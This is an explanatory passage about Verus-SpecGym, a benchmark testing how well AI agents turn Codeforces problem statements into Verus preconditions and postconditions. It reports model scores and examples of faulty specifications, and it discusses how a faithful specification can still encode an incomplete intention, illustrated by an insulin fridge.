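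AI can also turn an ordinary description into a formal specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. The AI agents had to write specifications for Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs. Each specification had a *precondition*, which defines the valid inputs, and a *postcondition*, which defines the correct outputs for each input.

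Agarwal and colleagues checked whether either part was too strict or too loose. They illustrated the four resulting tests with the task of finding the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from zero, or returning −1 if the number isn't there.

| The draft must | A draft that fails | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| accept valid inputs | requires every number to be larger than the one before | It rejects the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
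| reject invalid inputs | checks only the length of the list | It accepts the unsorted list 3, 2, 3 |
| accept correct outputs | doesn't allow −1 | It rejects −1 when the number is missing |
| reject incorrect outputs | allows any position where the number occurs | It accepts position 3 for the number 20, which first occurs at position 1 |

The test cases came from the website's official tests and from *hacks*, inputs that contestants designed to break one another's programs. Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus to check whether a draft accepted or rejected each case. A draft passed only if it was right on every case. The agents had up to 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem, and saw three sample cases that a correct draft should accept but none that it should reject.

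| Model | Passed every test | Passed the tests for valid inputs and correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Three open-weight models | 21.5–25.5% | 24.8–31.8% |

Newer models would probably score higher. The open-weight models scored low partly because Verus couldn't process some of their drafts, so their scores don't measure only how well they understood the problems.

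The gap between the two columns is the drafts that accepted everything they should but also accepted something wrong, about 19% of problems for GPT-5.3-Codex. These mistakes are especially dangerous because a verifier could then certify an incorrect program.

In one problem, the two numbers in each pair had to have no common factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's draft checked only that they weren't both even, so it accepted 3 and 6. In another, the task was to choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest value of $P^2/S$, where $P$ is the perimeter and $S$ is the area. From sticks of length 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 5, 8 and 8, the best choice is a 1-by-2 rectangle, which scores $6^2/2 = 18$. The draft checked only that the sticks formed a rectangle, so it would also accept a 2-by-8 rectangle, which scores 25.

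Some drafts left out a condition on the inputs. In one problem, the input rectangles were guaranteed to have a point shared by all of them or all but one. Gemini and GPT-5.3-Codex both omitted this guarantee, and without it nobody could prove a correct solution. Other drafts were too strict. For example, Gemini wrote a complicated postcondition that rejected correct answers.

The models often understood a problem well enough to solve it even when they specified it incorrectly. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification and each input had only one correct output. The model wrote a correct program for 153 of them (82%). Its specifications also varied between attempts. It wrote a correct specification at least once in three attempts on 75.6% of all problems, but in all three attempts on only 34.8%. The model did not judge its own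 drafts reliably, approving 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

### A faithful draft of an incomplete intention

Verus-SpecGym compares a draft specification with an intention that is already settled. The website's rules determine which outputs are correct, so a contestant's hack can expose an overlooked case but can't show that the problem's requirements are wrong. If $R_I$ is the set of input-output pairs that the problem's author wants to allow and $R_F$ is the set that the draft allows, a perfect draft has $R_F = R_I$, so it also allows any harmful behaviour that the author wrongly included in $R_I$.

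Suppose someone used the same method for the insulin fridge, and the stated intention was only that the temperature stay at or below 8 °C. A draft with that single limit would pass every test, but one that also prohibited freezing would fail because it would reject runs that the intention allows. The benchmark would therefore penalise an AI for noticing a harm that the stated intention left out.

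An AI could instead point out the omission and ask the user about it. Ammann wants auditing tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification. Such a tool might show the user a run that passes even though the fridge stays at −10 °C, and prompt them to say whether that is acceptable. A pharmacist would spot the problem immediately, but a software engineer might not know that freezing ruins insulin.
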